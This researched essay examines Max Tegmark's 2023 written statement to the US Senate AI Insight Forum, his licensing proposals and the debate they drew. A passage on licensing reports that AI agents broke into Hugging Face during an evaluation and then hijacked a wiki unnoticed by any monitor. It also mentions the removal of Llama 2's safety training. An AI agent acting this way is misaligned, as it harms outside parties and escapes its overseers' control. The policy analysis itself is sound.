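# Max Tegmark's 2023 Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum

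## What was the AI Insight Forum, and why was Tegmark there?

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. On October 24, 2023, he took part in a closed US Senate meeting, the second of nine "AI Insight Forums", and submitted a written statement. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, argued that the country could have nearly all the benefits of artificial intelligence without building systems that nobody can control. He asked Congress for audits and licenses for powerful systems, security standards, a federal AI authority, liability for developers, and public money for safety research.

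### Nine closed meetings

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, came up with the idea for the forums. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements, and then each senator gets five minutes for questions. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, a speech given in Washington on June 21, 2023, he said that AI would have become something different by the time Congress had worked through it that way. He wanted developers, executives, scientists, union leaders and some skeptics around one table, "doing years of work in a matter of months". He ran the meetings with Senators Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, both Republicans, and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a Democrat.

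The series ran from September 13 to December 6, 2023. After a general opening session, the senators discussed innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risk, and national security. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests over the nine sessions.

The notice for the first forum, obtained by Axios (2023), described the whole series as "a dialogue between experts rather than a traditional committee hearing or briefing". Other senators could attend that first session but could not make remarks or ask questions. The session was closed to reporters and the public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended, called closed-door sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making law, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023).

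The forum also had no bill to consider. Its four hosts called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, and their May 2024 policy document (the Senate Roadmap) described the forums as a complement to the committees, which would still draft the legislation. Rounds told the press after the last session that it was now up to the committees to say what interested them. A guest with a proposal was therefore trying to influence bills that other people might write later.

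Schumer's office posted the guests' written statements, and the appendix to the Roadmap links to one from every guest at the second forum except the economist Tyler Cowen. Outsiders depend on the senators' remarks and summaries, and on what guests told reporters afterward, to know what people said aloud. Tegmark's document is therefore much better evidence of what he wanted than any account of the discussion.

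### The second forum

Schumer gave the October session the theme of innovation, which he divided into two kinds. In his Senate speech the week before, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight Forum*, he defined "transformational" innovation as the kind that unlocks cures, improves education and protects the food supply. He used "sustainable" innovation to mean the guardrails that reduce AI's risks and the chance that the technology becomes "unmanageable or worse". This is an odd use of the word, since most people would call guardrails regulation, but it suited Tegmark well because it let him talk about catastrophe within the meeting's theme.

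The October meeting lasted three hours, half as long as the first. More than 65 senators had come in September to see Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People at the October meeting told VentureBeat that about 20 senators and 60 staff members came for at least part of it.

The working group listed 21 guests. Three were investors: Marc Andreessen, John Doerr and Steve Case. Executives came from the AI company Cohere, the payments firm Stripe, the chipmaker Micron, the biotechnology firm AbSci and the supply-chain firm Altana. Half a dozen were academics, including Cowen, the former MIT president Rafael Reif, and two scholars who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Derrick Johnson represented the NAACP, a civil rights group, and Amanda Ballantyne represented the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, a labor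 federation. The rest, including Tegmark, led policy or research groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology and EleutherAI, which builds openly available models. No guests came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, the three companies whose chiefs Tegmark named in his statement.

The hosts had reason to want Tegmark there, since Schumer had promised panels with opposing views and Tegmark was one of the best-known critics of the race to build stronger models. VentureBeat reported that some people had expected him and Andreessen, who had published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" the week before, to drown out everyone else. His place in this session, rather than the one on long-term risk, is more surprising. The guests at that session, held in December, included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the document that made Tegmark's institute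 famous.

### FLI and the pause letter

Tegmark co-founded FLI, which has carried out research, advocacy, grantmaking and education since 2014. In 2017 it coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for developing AI. Part of his research at MIT is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how and why neural networks behave as they do. VentureBeat noted that FLI had previously received money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. The institute replied that it had taken none from affiliated funders since 2020.

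Most people who had heard of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) knew it for *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), its open letter of March 22. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

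Bengio and Russell headed the list of signatories, which also included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a few researchers at DeepMind. The prominent names did not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Tegmark told the senators that more than 30,000 people had signed by October. Miller gave a total of nearly 34,000 in December 2023, while the Future of Life Institute now lists 31,810. At least seven of the prominent signatories were guests at the forums: Musk, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin at the first, Tegmark at the second, the economist Daron Acemoglu at the one on the workforce, and Bengio and Russell in December.

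No pause followed. When the six months ran out, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that companies were "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, added that no new laws had passed. FLI claimed only that the letter had started a worldwide conversation about AI risk. The signatories had also listed measures for governments to take alongside a pause, and the October statement comes from those.

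### From seven recommendations to five

Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute set these measures out in detail in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The paper makes seven recommendations: outside auditing and certification, control of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability, measures against model leaks, funding for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content. Tegmark made five recommendations in October.

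Two of his terms need explaining first. A general-purpose AI system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody designed it for; a "narrow" system does one kind of job. "Uncontrollable AI" is his name for what others call superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, which he says humans by definition cannot control. The five recommendations were these:

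1. Before deploying a highly capable general-purpose system, or a narrow one for a high-risk use such as critical infrastructure, a developer should have to pass an independent audit (an assessment by someone other than the developer) and obtain a license (the government's permission), with the burden of proof on the developer to show that the system is suitable.
2. Developers of advanced AI should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards, and anyone who buys or rents a large amount of computing hardware, or conducts a large training run, should have to register.
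3. One central federal authority should monitor, evaluate and regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies on the rest.
4. Developers of advanced general-purpose systems should be liable for the harm that their systems cause, and Congress should make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, does not cover what an AI system generates.
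5. The federal government should spend more on technical safety research, on ways of measuring the risks of advanced AI, and on countermeasures against misuse and unforeseen behavior.

The biggest change since April is in the first item. In April, FLI proposed mandatory certification by accredited private auditors, modeled on the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act. That proposal already put the burden of proof on developers, who had to demonstrate that they had taken appropriate measures against risk and disclose whatever risk remained. In October, Tegmark added a licensing requirement and a test of whether the expected benefits outweigh the harms. He also wrote that the government should refuse licenses for uncontrollable AI, at least until "we can be absolutely certain" that adequate protocols exist.

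By the summer, FLI had moved from certificates to licenses. In a July 25 statement, *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'*, Aguirre (2023) asked Congress to require licenses for deployment, conditional on developers proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical". In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*). FLI then joined the youth group Encode Justice in writing to the four forum hosts and four members of the House. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, backed a tiered federal regime similar to the Blumenthal–Hawley one. Licensing was therefore already under discussion in the Senate when Tegmark proposed it at the forum.

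Other proposals became milder. In April, FLI wanted governments to require a completed risk assessment before anyone could use large amounts of computing power, and it wanted chips with built-in software that could alert regulators to unauthorized training runs. In October, Tegmark asked instead for registration, and for auditors to examine a developer's safety protocols before training began. FLI had also wanted developers to be strictly liable, meaning responsible for harm even if they weren't careless, and to share liability with the companies that deploy their systems. Tegmark asked only for "liability" without saying which kind, though his point about Section 230 was new. His statement left out FLI's requests that national agencies eventually coordinate through an international body and that any national AI laboratory spend 25 percent of its resources on safety projects. International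 coordination was less relevant to a statement for US senators, which was also much shorter than FLI's April proposals.

Two of the seven recommendations no longer appeared as separate items, including the one on tracking leaks. In early March 2023, someone had leaked LLaMA, a Meta model with restricted access, onto the open internet, and Meta could not find out who. In response, FLI had recommended requiring a watermark, a hidden mark in each copy of a model that would identify the leaker. Tegmark dropped the watermark but was still concerned about leaks, and arguably broadened that concern. He proposed security standards to prevent theft, and he wanted licenses to limit the deliberate publication of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run and alter it.

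The October list contains none of FLI's April proposals on AI-generated content, which called for standards for telling synthetic media from real, laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and a legal duty of loyalty for AI systems that give financial or legal advice. The list also gives less space to everyday harms. FLI had opened its April case for audits with the example of a credit-scoring system that discriminates, whereas Tegmark thought that existing rules in finance, health care, education and employment might often be enough for narrow AI, with minor adjustments.

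He did not ask the senators for a pause either, although in July Aguirre had still put the power to impose one at the top of his list for Congress. Tegmark described the letter, said that many headlines had missed its assurance that it did not mean stopping AI development in general, and moved on to his recommendations. His proposal to refuse licenses for uncontrollable AI would do part of what a pause would do, but with a different scope. The letter would have stopped work on any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Under the October plan, developers could keep building stronger systems if they could get them licensed, and the ban on superintelligence had no end date.

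## Why did Tegmark say innovation depends on regulation, and did the forum agree?

A ban on superintelligence is easier to defend if the country would lose little by it. In the first half of his statement, Tegmark tried to show that the benefits of AI do not depend on superintelligence. He then argued that regulation would help the industry, because a catastrophe would set it back much further than careful oversight would.

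### From three kinds of AI to a case for regulation

Tegmark sorted AI systems into three categories: narrow, controllable general-purpose, and uncontrollable. He wrote that systems in the second category could be as capable as the brightest people and might surpass them in some fields.

Tegmark believed that narrow, controllable systems had already brought great advances in fields such as biochemistry, medicine and weather forecasting. He cited experts who thought that the models of 2023, with more tuning and creative use, could deliver "nearly all of the benefits from AI we have thus far conceived" and several decades of accelerating growth.

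Tegmark disagreed with OpenAI's May 2023 claim that superintelligence would be difficult to stop because it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". He thought companies were racing toward this uncontrollable kind of AI, at the expense of safety, because the most powerful system attracts investment and profit. Profit is probably only part of the explanation. A company that expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway has a reason to get there first, even if it cares little about money, and so does a government. Tegmark argued that winning would not help governments, since the United States could lose its stability, its security and "possibly even our species" by racing.

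Tegmark offered social media as a warning. Companies built algorithms that recommend posts based on users' behavior, and promised that these would connect people and show them better content. He wrote that because the companies put engagement first, the algorithms came to favor negative emotion, extreme views and fabricated news, and foreign adversaries exploited them. The example illustrates well how a system can meet its makers' target and still do damage that nobody planned. It fits his three categories less well, because a recommendation algorithm is a narrow system, and he thought narrow AI would often need only minor changes to existing rules.

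Tegmark's models for regulating AI were the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration, which he credited with making planes and medicines safe while their industries flourished. In the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, he recommended following the example of biotechnology, with a new agency setting safety standards and companies proving their products safe through audits and quantitative analysis.

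The comparison has some force, since people are more willing to take a drug when someone other than the seller has checked it. But many critics find the FDA's approvals too slow and conservative, as Tyler Cowen (2023) noted in a column on what he had told the senators. He warned that this problem could become much worse if AI doubled or tripled the number of candidate drugs. He wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own fields, for example when it gives medical advice, and opposed licensing AI services as such for now.

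The last step in Tegmark's argument is to redefine "innovation". He complained that the companies used the word to mean scaling up to the most powerful system possible, and defined it instead as "manifesting new ideas that make life better". This makes his thesis partly true by definition. If a harmful invention does not count as innovation, any rule that prevents harm promotes innovation, whatever it does to the pace of research. The definition does not show whether licensing would slow American companies down. For evidence on that, Tegmark turned to nuclear power.

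### Did Three Mile Island ruin the nuclear industry?

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Tegmark blamed a mechanical failure, which poor training and safety procedures made worse. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which developed the faulty mechanism, had already found the design problem, but customers got no warning. With sufficient oversight, he wrote, the crisis "could likely have been avoided". The accident turned the public against nuclear power and prompted rules that made new plants too expensive. He described the result as a "near-complete shuttering" of the industry, with no new plants authorized for more than 30 years.

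However, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors well before the accident. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders canceled | Construction permits issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
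| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Money was a large part of the trouble. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities put off about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, as their finances worsened and they lowered their demand forecasts. Montgomery and Quirk (1978), in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, were already describing a "rags-to-riches-to-rags story" fourteen months before the Three Mile Island accident. The reported cost of a new plant had risen from about $150 per kilowatt around 1970 to $560 in 1976, although they cautioned that the early figures were too low. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40 percent of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

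The industry also did not shut down afterward. The Energy Information Administration counted 69 operable US reactors at the end of 1979 and 112 in 1990. The number grew because utilities finished many of the plants they had already ordered. Nuclear plants produced about three times as much electricity in 2003 as in 1979.

The accident still harmed the industry. Utilities canceled 48 reactor orders in the four years from 1979 to 1982, compared with 46 in the previous five years, and they placed no new ones for the rest of the century. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) concluded that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. The accident may well have prevented a recovery in the 1980s. But the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, which also calls the accident a major setback, attributes the lack of construction starts between 1977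 and 2013 largely to cheaper gas and construction delays, whereas Tegmark mentions only the accident.

A second problem is more awkward for Tegmark because it concerns regulation itself. Montgomery and Quirk studied why nuclear costs had risen so fast. They attributed the increases up to 1970 mostly to bottlenecks in construction, equipment supply and licensing. After 1970, they found, the main cause was changes that outside groups had won by intervening in licensing: environmental reviews, antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards. Those changes may have been justified, but they helped make nuclear power uncompetitive before any disaster had turned the public against it. An opponent of AI licensing could use the same history to argue that regulation stifled the nuclear industry.

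The damaged reactor also had a federal license. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission, found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. The agency could label a problem that affected several plants "generic" and then finish licensing a plant without solving it.

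Tegmark could fairly reply that he asked for *sufficient* oversight, and a license alone is not sufficient. He said the nuclear industry had lacked quality checks on materials, robust audits of operating conditions, and training standards for emergencies. His AI proposal would likewise monitor systems throughout their lifetime. The commission's criticism supports him on all of this, but it also means that Congress could create the agency and the licenses he wanted and still get poor oversight. Unless someone specifies in advance what counts as sufficient, an advocate of regulation can always say after an accident that there was too little of it.

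### More powerful, or uncontrollable?

"We do not need more powerful systems to reap these benefits," Tegmark wrote of the models available in 2023. If he meant this literally, he turned out to be wrong. By 2026, AI models were solving open mathematical problems and completing long programming jobs that were far beyond GPT-4. People had conceived of such uses before October 2023, so they count among the benefits he meant. His "nearly all" was therefore too strong, although companies and hospitals could have got much more out of GPT-4 than they did.

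His own categories suggest a better version of the claim. Tegmark only needed to say that controllable systems were enough, however strong they become, not that the models of 2023 were. This version fits the title he gave this part of the statement, "Innovation does not require uncontrollable AI". A model that beats every living mathematician is still in the second category if people can match it in enough other fields. The progress since 2023 does not refute this version, but it makes the border between the categories far more important. Somewhere between "some domains" and "virtually all cognitive tasks", a system would go from eligible for a license to forbidden, and Tegmark did not say how a regulator would find that point.

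Tegmark put the border there because he thought that nobody could control the systems beyond it, "by definition". But a definition cannot settle this, because how capable a system is and whether people can control it are separate questions. Control also depends on what the system is trying to do, what it has access to, and what tools its supervisors have. Greater capability probably makes control harder, since a system that can out-plan its supervisors can also find the gaps in their precautions. This is a serious argument, and many researchers accept it, but Tegmark wrote "by definition" instead of making it.

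Later in the statement, he also left open whether such AI could be controlled. He wanted the government to refuse licenses for uncontrollable AI "at least until" people could be certain of keeping it in check, which would make no sense if control were impossible by definition. Two years later, in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), he argued for banning superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The 2023 statement is best read as making a similar argument, that nobody should build such a system yet because nobody yet knows how to control it.

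Tegmark's description of the second category as controllable is doubtful too. He works on interpretability, and he told the senators that there was "still much work to be done" before anyone could reliably understand and predict the most advanced systems of the day, which he placed in that category. He may have meant only that people could still switch them off or withdraw them, which is a much weaker form of control than the reliability he wanted from AI.

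At the end of the statement, Tegmark raised the standard again and asked for systems that are "provably safe and controllable". In mathematics and computer science, a proof about a program shows that it will meet a written specification whatever input it receives. In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AI with this kind of proof that it satisfies requirements set by humans, and using AI to help find the proofs.

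The hard part is writing the requirements. A programmer can state exactly what it means for a program never to send out a password, but nobody can do the same for "never harm anyone", because that would take an accurate mathematical description of people and of how the system's outputs affect them. A proof based on an inaccurate description might not hold in the real world.

It is also unclear whether Tegmark wanted this standard for licenses. No large language model in use in 2023 could have met it, and he wanted the country to keep enjoying those models. The "proof" he asked developers to give regulators was probably closer to the strong test evidence a drug company gives the FDA. Developers could produce such evidence, but it would leave some risk, so it could not provide the absolute certainty he required before anyone builds superintelligence.

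### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen's views were the furthest from Tegmark's among the guests. He argued in his manifesto that AI might save lives and that a pause that allows preventable deaths "is a form of murder", according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Axios also reported that Schumer listened to him.

Andreessen had a real argument, though "murder" is an absurd word for a disagreement about policy. If delaying AI delays a cure, people will die of the disease in the meantime, and a regulator who looks only at accidents will never count them. Cowen's complaint about the FDA is a milder form of the same idea. Tegmark's claim about existing systems was in effect his answer, because delay causes few deaths if the models people already have can provide nearly all the benefits. This answer is weaker now that later models have gone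 so far beyond those of 2023, and a licensing system that held back useful, controllable models would do some harm. But Andreessen's argument also holds only if AI does not kill more people than it saves. Tegmark denied this for superintelligence, and the deaths caused by delay are not evidence against him.

The two men also disagreed about the technology. In his own statement to the forum, Andreessen treated the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why a model produces a given answer, as solved. Tegmark was much closer to the truth. Researchers have since learned to trace some of the steps inside a model, but they still cannot fully explain how a large one reaches its answers.

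### What happened in the room

Tegmark left the meeting frustrated. He told TIME he had tried to raise the "crazy, reckless race toward superintelligence" and another guest had shut him down. He compared the attitude to climate denial and said he felt as if he were in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which scientists cannot get anyone to take an approaching comet seriously. In FedScoop's *Sen. Chuck Schumer’s second AI Insight Forum covers increased R&D funding* (2023), he praised Schumer's interest in sustainable innovation but described "a great unwillingness" to discuss existential risks or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He said he was the only one who really raised the subject, and that another speaker had explicitly said they shouldn't talk about it.

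In the Washington Examiner's milder account, the other speaker "recommended" leaving superintelligence out of that event. None of the three outlets named the speaker. The objection may have been partly about the agenda, since Schumer had already promised a separate forum on "doomsday scenarios". Miller reported that Schumer opened that forum in December by asking every guest to estimate the probability of doom.

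Tegmark's timeline helps explain his hurry. He told the Examiner he was convinced that AI could become smarter than humans within three years. He said "could", so this was not quite a prediction, but the three years ended in October 2026 without a system that fits his definition of superintelligence.

Other guests enjoyed the meeting more. Asked about topics such as existential risk, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told VentureBeat that "the expected issues came up but didn't dominate". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that "luckily" the conversation had been more nuanced than that. These accounts are compatible with Tegmark's. Someone mentioned extinction and the group moved on, which dismayed Tegmark and relieved Givens.

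The forum did consider his proposals for regulation. Evan Smith, who runs Altana, said the most extreme positions in the room included a new federal agency to license "all things AI", and he was glad to hear firm objections to it. He found Andreessen "provocative" but called the debate healthy. Givens told Miller that the tension over regulation was "very visible in the room" but didn't seem insurmountable. Venkatasubramanian was pleasantly surprised by how forcefully some of the business guests argued for regulation, but he wished they had spent more time on specific frameworks. It was easy for those guests to support regulation in general because nobody had to agree on what the rules would say.

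Much of the conversation was about other things. Ylli Bajraktari, head of a nonprofit that works on technology and national security, told FedScoop that it centered on research funding, skilled workers and safeguards. The guests also discussed more visas for foreign specialists, and Bajraktari said there was agreement that someone should study AI's immediate effect on jobs. Senator Rounds described broad consensus, with disagreements over large language models, privacy, and who controls the data behind AI tools. He wanted something like ASTM, which publishes voluntary technical standards, to act as a "good referee". Such a body would be much weaker than the authority Tegmark wanted.

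Engadget's *The US Senate and Silicon Valley reconvene for a second AI Insight* reports that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, said responsible and "properly regulated" AI could improve working conditions and build prosperity. She worried that AI would threaten jobs and rights if workers had no part in developing it.

### The points Schumer said were agreed

Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate’s Second AI Insight Forum* that "almost all" of the experts wanted sustained federal investment in AI. His office released these remarks "as prepared for delivery", so he had probably settled on many of the conclusions before the discussion. The next day, he told the Senate in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success Of The Second Bipartisan* that there had been "universal agreement" on investing significant resources. This claim has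 some support from Venkatasubramanian, who told TIME that every hand went up when Schumer asked whether AI innovation would require significant federal funding.

In the same speech, Schumer said everyone had agreed, as they had at the first forum, that the government had to be involved. He reported that Congress had little time to act and that both parties wanted to keep China from taking the lead. Many speakers had warned that a Chinese lead would spread authoritarian values. Tegmark told the Washington Examiner that he also worried about China's use of AI, but that superintelligence built in the United States deserved equal concern. He said lobbyists were using China to influence regulation.

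Schumer's final point was that the country needed both transformational and sustainable innovation. He discussed job loss, racial and gender bias, and economic displacement under sustainable innovation. He did not mention superintelligence, audits or licenses. But he said that companies could not be expected to provide guardrails on their own, and that without any, "the whole AI enterprise, could go off the rails". Tegmark had drawn much the same lesson from the Three Mile Island accident.

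## How would a license for powerful AI work, and could it?

Tegmark describes his licensing scheme in two paragraphs. They give the order of the steps, but a regulator would still have to decide most of the details a company would want to know.

### From the training run to the market

Under Tegmark's proposal, auditors would examine a company's safety and security protocols before it starts training a new general-purpose model. Tegmark did not say whether a bad result would stop the training run, and for ordinary systems he required a license only "before deployment". That leaves a gap, because a model can do damage before its developer releases it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation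 in July 2026. A license that applies only at release would not cover such an evaluation. An auditor who inspected the test environment beforehand might find the weakness in time, but would also need the power to delay the evaluation.

After training, auditors would assess the model's risks, its reliability and the ethical questions it raised. The model would have to pose no "undue risk" to individuals or society, and the expected benefits of deploying it would have to outweigh the risks and side effects. Under Tegmark's rule, a company that could not show its model was suitable would have to keep it off the market, even if nobody could show it was dangerous. By contrast, software companies in the United States can normally release a product without permission, and a regulator or plaintiff has to show afterward that it did harm.

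Weighing benefits against risks would be very hard. For example, a model might be expected to save 50 lives a year through better medical advice, but might also help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The regulator should refuse the license if the chance of that epidemic is one in 10,000 a year, an expected loss of 100 lives, but approve it if the chance is one in 100,000, an expected loss of 10. No test can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the decision would rest on a guess.

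Auditors would consider what could happen if the company published the model weights, and the regulator would limit publication and access where necessary as a condition of the license. Tegmark called publication "irreversible", since nobody can recall the copies. The license would also require the company to monitor the system and report problems throughout its lifetime, much as drug companies report side effects.

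But a company can only report what it notices. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models hijacked a German wiki for two months. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), no monitoring system caught this, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet.

Uncontrollable AI would get no license. Tegmark wrote here of approval for "development", so a regulator would have to recognize a superintelligence before anyone had built it. The planned training compute gives only a rough idea of how capable a model will be. To enforce the ban, the government would need the power to refuse large training runs, but Tegmark's second recommendation would only make companies register them.

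Tegmark also did not define "highly-capable", and he gave critical infrastructure as his only example of a high-risk use. He did not say who would choose or pay the auditors, or whether a company would need a new license each time it updated a model. The phrase "absolutely certain" is clear enough, but a regulator who took it literally would never lift the ban.

### Which systems would need one?

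Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute gave some of these details in their letter of October 25, 2023, the day after the forum. They wanted the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models, with an evaluation covering bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. They wanted an agency like the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to run the system, which is an odd choice because that agency lets carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of approving them before sale.

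Blumenthal and Hawley, whose approach the two groups supported, had given GPT-4 as an example of a model their rules would cover and facial recognition as an example of a high-risk use. The senators proposed to license companies, whereas Tegmark wanted a license for each system. A company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit it. Licensing companies would be easier to run, because the agency would not have to rule on every model, but it would also be weaker, since a company with good procedures can still build a dangerous model.

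FLI offered numbers in June 2024. Under the proposals in the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), a model would need an independent audit and a license for distribution if it exceeded any one of several triggers, such as:

- 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute
- 100 billion parameters, another name for the model weights
- 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data
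- a chosen score on a test of capability or risk

FLI took the compute figure from the European Union's AI Act. President Biden's October 2023 executive order had used a figure ten times higher. FLI wanted several triggers because a developer could game a single one, and better methods might produce a dangerous model with less computing power.

The triggers do not fit together well, though. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

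training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model exactly at both size triggers, the result is 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the compute trigger. A model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

The token trigger causes the most problems. In April 2024, Meta released the smaller version of Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula, the training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 percent of the compute trigger. The model is small enough to run on a good home computer, but its training data exceeded the token trigger more than sevenfold, which alone would have meant it needed a license.

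FLI said that a compute threshold of 10^25 would apply to fewer than 10 systems then in existence. The token trigger would add many more, including models that nobody thought especially dangerous. These numbers were examples that Congress could easily change. It could use training compute to decide who needs a security review before training, when there is no model to test, and capability tests to decide who needs a license afterward. Someone other than the developers would have to run those tests, because developers would have a reason to make their models score badly.

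### Would licenses protect the leading companies?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen argued that chief executives who call for regulation stand to gain a cartel that the government protects from new competitors. Sam Altman had given him some grounds for suspicion a few weeks earlier by telling senators that he would create an agency to license the most capable models. At the forum, Evan Smith objected to an agency that licensed "all things AI", which would be much broader than Tegmark's plan.

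The economic argument is sound up to a point. An audit that costs $5 million is a minor expense for a company that spends a billion on training, but it could put a startup out of business. FLI replied that less capable systems would face fewer requirements, and that small developers cannot afford to train the most powerful ones. This is a good answer if the compute trigger decides who needs a license, but it fails for the token trigger, which covers the kind of model that a smaller company can afford to train.

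The leading companies have also been less keen on licenses than Andreessen expected. By May 2025, Altman was telling senators that it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, according to *a live look at the senate ai hearing*. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, but The Next Web noted that OpenAI based them on requirements it says it already meets. Big companies seem to want rules they can satisfy without changing much, rather than a regulator who could refuse a release.

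### Can anyone prove that a general-purpose model is safe?

Tyler Cowen wanted regulators to judge AI in particular fields. The main reason to agree with him is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, let alone show that they are all harmless. A drug company, by contrast, has to show that one substance helps with one disease at a stated dose.

A developer could try to prove narrower claims, such as that its model cannot guide a beginner through making a pathogen, or that its safeguards hold when experts spend weeks trying to break them. A regulator could check a finite list of such claims. But the list would omit dangers that nobody has thought of, and the claims get harder to prove as models improve. Once a model has the dangerous knowledge, the developer has to rely on the safeguards alone.

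Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and found that it fits badly in several places. The "product" is hard to define, for instance, when several firms may help build and adapt one model. The harms are also too uncertain for anyone to assign them good probabilities, and some could spread well beyond the system's users. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

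Licensing powerful AI depends mainly on developing better tests. The FDA can demand a trial with a control group and an agreed measure of success, and AI has no equivalent. FLI conceded in 2024 that no established benchmark could determine a model's capacity for hazardous behavior without extensive testing on several measures. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and warned for similar reasons that Congress could adopt a rule that does not match the harm it is meant to prevent.

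A licensing law might make AI companies produce information about their systems that would not otherwise exist. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, stressed in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA does this with the companies it regulates. The modern system of drug trials largely grew up after 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs work. On the present evidence, Congress could require outside testing of the few largest AI systems and let a regulator delay a release if the tests went badly. It could not yet sensibly require proof that a model's benefits exceed its risks, unless it wanted to stop nearly every release.

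### What would happen to open models?

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He wrote that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few hands, and that governments should regulate the uses of AI rather than the development of models.

Tegmark did not propose to ban open models, but his conditions would be very hard for them to meet. A developer that has published its model weights cannot see who is running them, so it could hardly monitor the system throughout its life. FLI proposed in 2024 that auditors should assume someone will remove an open model's safeguards and train it further to add new abilities. That assumption was reasonable, since researchers had already removed the safety training from versions of Meta's Llama 2 at little cost. Under FLI's proposal, the authorities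 could suspend publication if the safeguards were insufficient.

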